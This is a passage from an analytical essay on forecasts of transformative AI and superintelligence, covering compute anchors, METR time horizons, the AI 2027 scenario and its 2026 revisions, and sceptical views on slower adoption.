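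In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra revived the brain as a threshold, asking how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. Her biological comparisons ranged from the calculations a brain performs while growing up, around 10^24, to all those performed by nervous systems during evolution, around 10^41. She gave even odds of such a model by about 2050, and in 2022 moved the date to 2040. Crossing the gap of 17 powers of ten would take 113 years if compute doubled every two years, but only about 15 if it grew 13-fold a year. Fast growth makes the exact threshold less important, as Kurzweil had argued, but only while budgets can grow enough to sustain it.

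Other forecasters follow the cost of reaching a given test score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that this cost falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. The decline was much faster on one test of PhD-level science, where the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This series tracks the price of a correct answer rather than the price of a calculation, which Nordhaus tracked. It shows how soon an existing ability becomes cheap, but not when a new one will appear.

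### The length of tasks

Forecasters now most often cite the time horizon, a measure introduced by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. To measure it, METR gave software tasks to AI models and to skilled people, and recorded how long the people took. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster doubling, about every four months, from 2024. By extending the trend, it projected that models would reach tasks that take a person a month between late 2028 and early 2031.

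The required reliability is also a threshold. Horizons at 80% reliability are roughly a fifth as long, so models reach any given length 16 months later if the horizon doubles every seven months. The 80% record was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and in May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The next table extends the trend from that point.

| Length of task at 80% reliability | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
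|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | early 2027 | late 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | late 2029 | spring 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | late 2031 | mid-2029 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the eight-hour mark in 2030, and its median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Both dates are later than those in either column. None of these task lengths clearly corresponds to human intelligence. A person's working year also includes choosing what to work on and noticing that the plan was wrong. The tasks also come from software, where a program can often check the result.

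The curve matters as much as the length. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, rested partly on a forecast in which each doubling of the horizon could take 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings would together take only ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This is hyperbolic growth again, which reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's four-year sum. Supporters of the forecast can argue that an infinite horizon isn't absurd in the way infinite speed is, because it means only that a model can do tasks of any length, but the 10% was a judgment rather than a measurement.

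### The revisions of *AI 2027*

In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Its authors have since moved their dates in both directions. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". By April 2026 his date for AI that can do all the coding at an AI company was 2028, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. In August he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep only its AI systems as researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

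In November 2026 the group returned to its original forecast year, 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher that year if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that the models' score on a combined index of tests had risen by 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, or about 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would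 be otherwise, five months ahead of the scenario.

The group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive. A result that unlikely suggests that either the model or the estimate is wrong. The group blames the model, which is reasonable given how often forecasters have underestimated AI lately, but the estimate is also uncertain. It depends on how METR rates the difficulty of each test, and under other assumptions the factor ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. METR also removed from the public report its evidence that training compute could not explain the change. As for the index, whether 29 points is nearly twice as much progress as 15 depends on how the scale was built, which is the same problem Walsh raised about intelligence.

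Lifland and colleagues list several other extrapolations, and most agree closely. Extending the recent pace linearly gives July or September 2027, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them, extended exponentially, give mid-2028. The group's model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods draw on a few months of data from one company. Some also rely on what its staff believe about their own productivity, and METR's 2025 trial of programmers showed that such beliefs can be very wrong.

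### Different events under the same name

The dates in circulation at the end of 2026 refer to different events, as Vinge's and Kurzweil's did.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces human researchers at an AI company | 2027 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | A computer passes a strict Turing test | 2029 |
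| Kurzweil, 2024 | The singularity | 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusual in scoring its own predictions each year. Lee reports that of its ten predictions for the past year, two came true, five partly did and three failed. But the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say in advance how to score its forecast for 2027. The expert panel's strict definition requires a commercial system to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, in every such occupation, for at most five times what a person would cost. A company could automate its own research long before any system met that standard in law, nursing administration and tax advice, so the forecasts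 in the first two rows of the table could come true without refuting the one in the last.

Kurzweil has not changed his dates, but they now fall in the middle of the range of forecasts. His 2029 date was optimistic when he first published it, and the AI Futures Project now expects machines to surpass human researchers in 2027.

### Forecasts of a slower change

Jin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They model AI as a series of overlapping S-curves and fit the sum to historical statistics on AI, with counts of AI papers as a check. In their fit, the current deep-learning wave grew fastest around 2024 and declines around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamentally new technology appears.

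It is hard to locate the midpoint of an S-curve from data that have barely passed it, and Makarenko's forecast of digital data failed for this reason. Counts of papers also measure how many people work on AI, which could level off while the systems keep improving. Epoch AI (2026) reported in January that capabilities were accelerating on leading tests, helped by models that reason step by step before answering, and METR's estimate also suggests acceleration. If either is right about capabilities, 2024 was not the peak. But the forecast's condition about new technology makes it hard to refute, since its supporters could call reasoning models the start of a new wave.

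Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is progressing rapidly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that when it changes society will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on how fast models improve. They allow that AI may automate AI research but don't assume that superintelligence would result. They also see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results a computer can verify, where AI improves very quickly.

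That gap is a problem for current extrapolations in particular. METR's time horizons are based on software tasks, and most of the tests in its index for Anthropic have clear goals and checkable results. If progress on open-ended work is much slower, these charts cover only the work where AI is improving fastest, and the dates they give are too early for the rest. The AI Futures Project can reply that much of AI research is also checkable, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error, so fast progress on checkable work may be enough to start the feedback. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder to check, and the group tries to measure that skill in its extrapolation of "research taste".

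The surveys don't measure how much institutions will slow adoption, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. The gap between the two can be large. Concorde made supersonic passenger travel feasible in the 1970s, but fifty years later no airline offers it.
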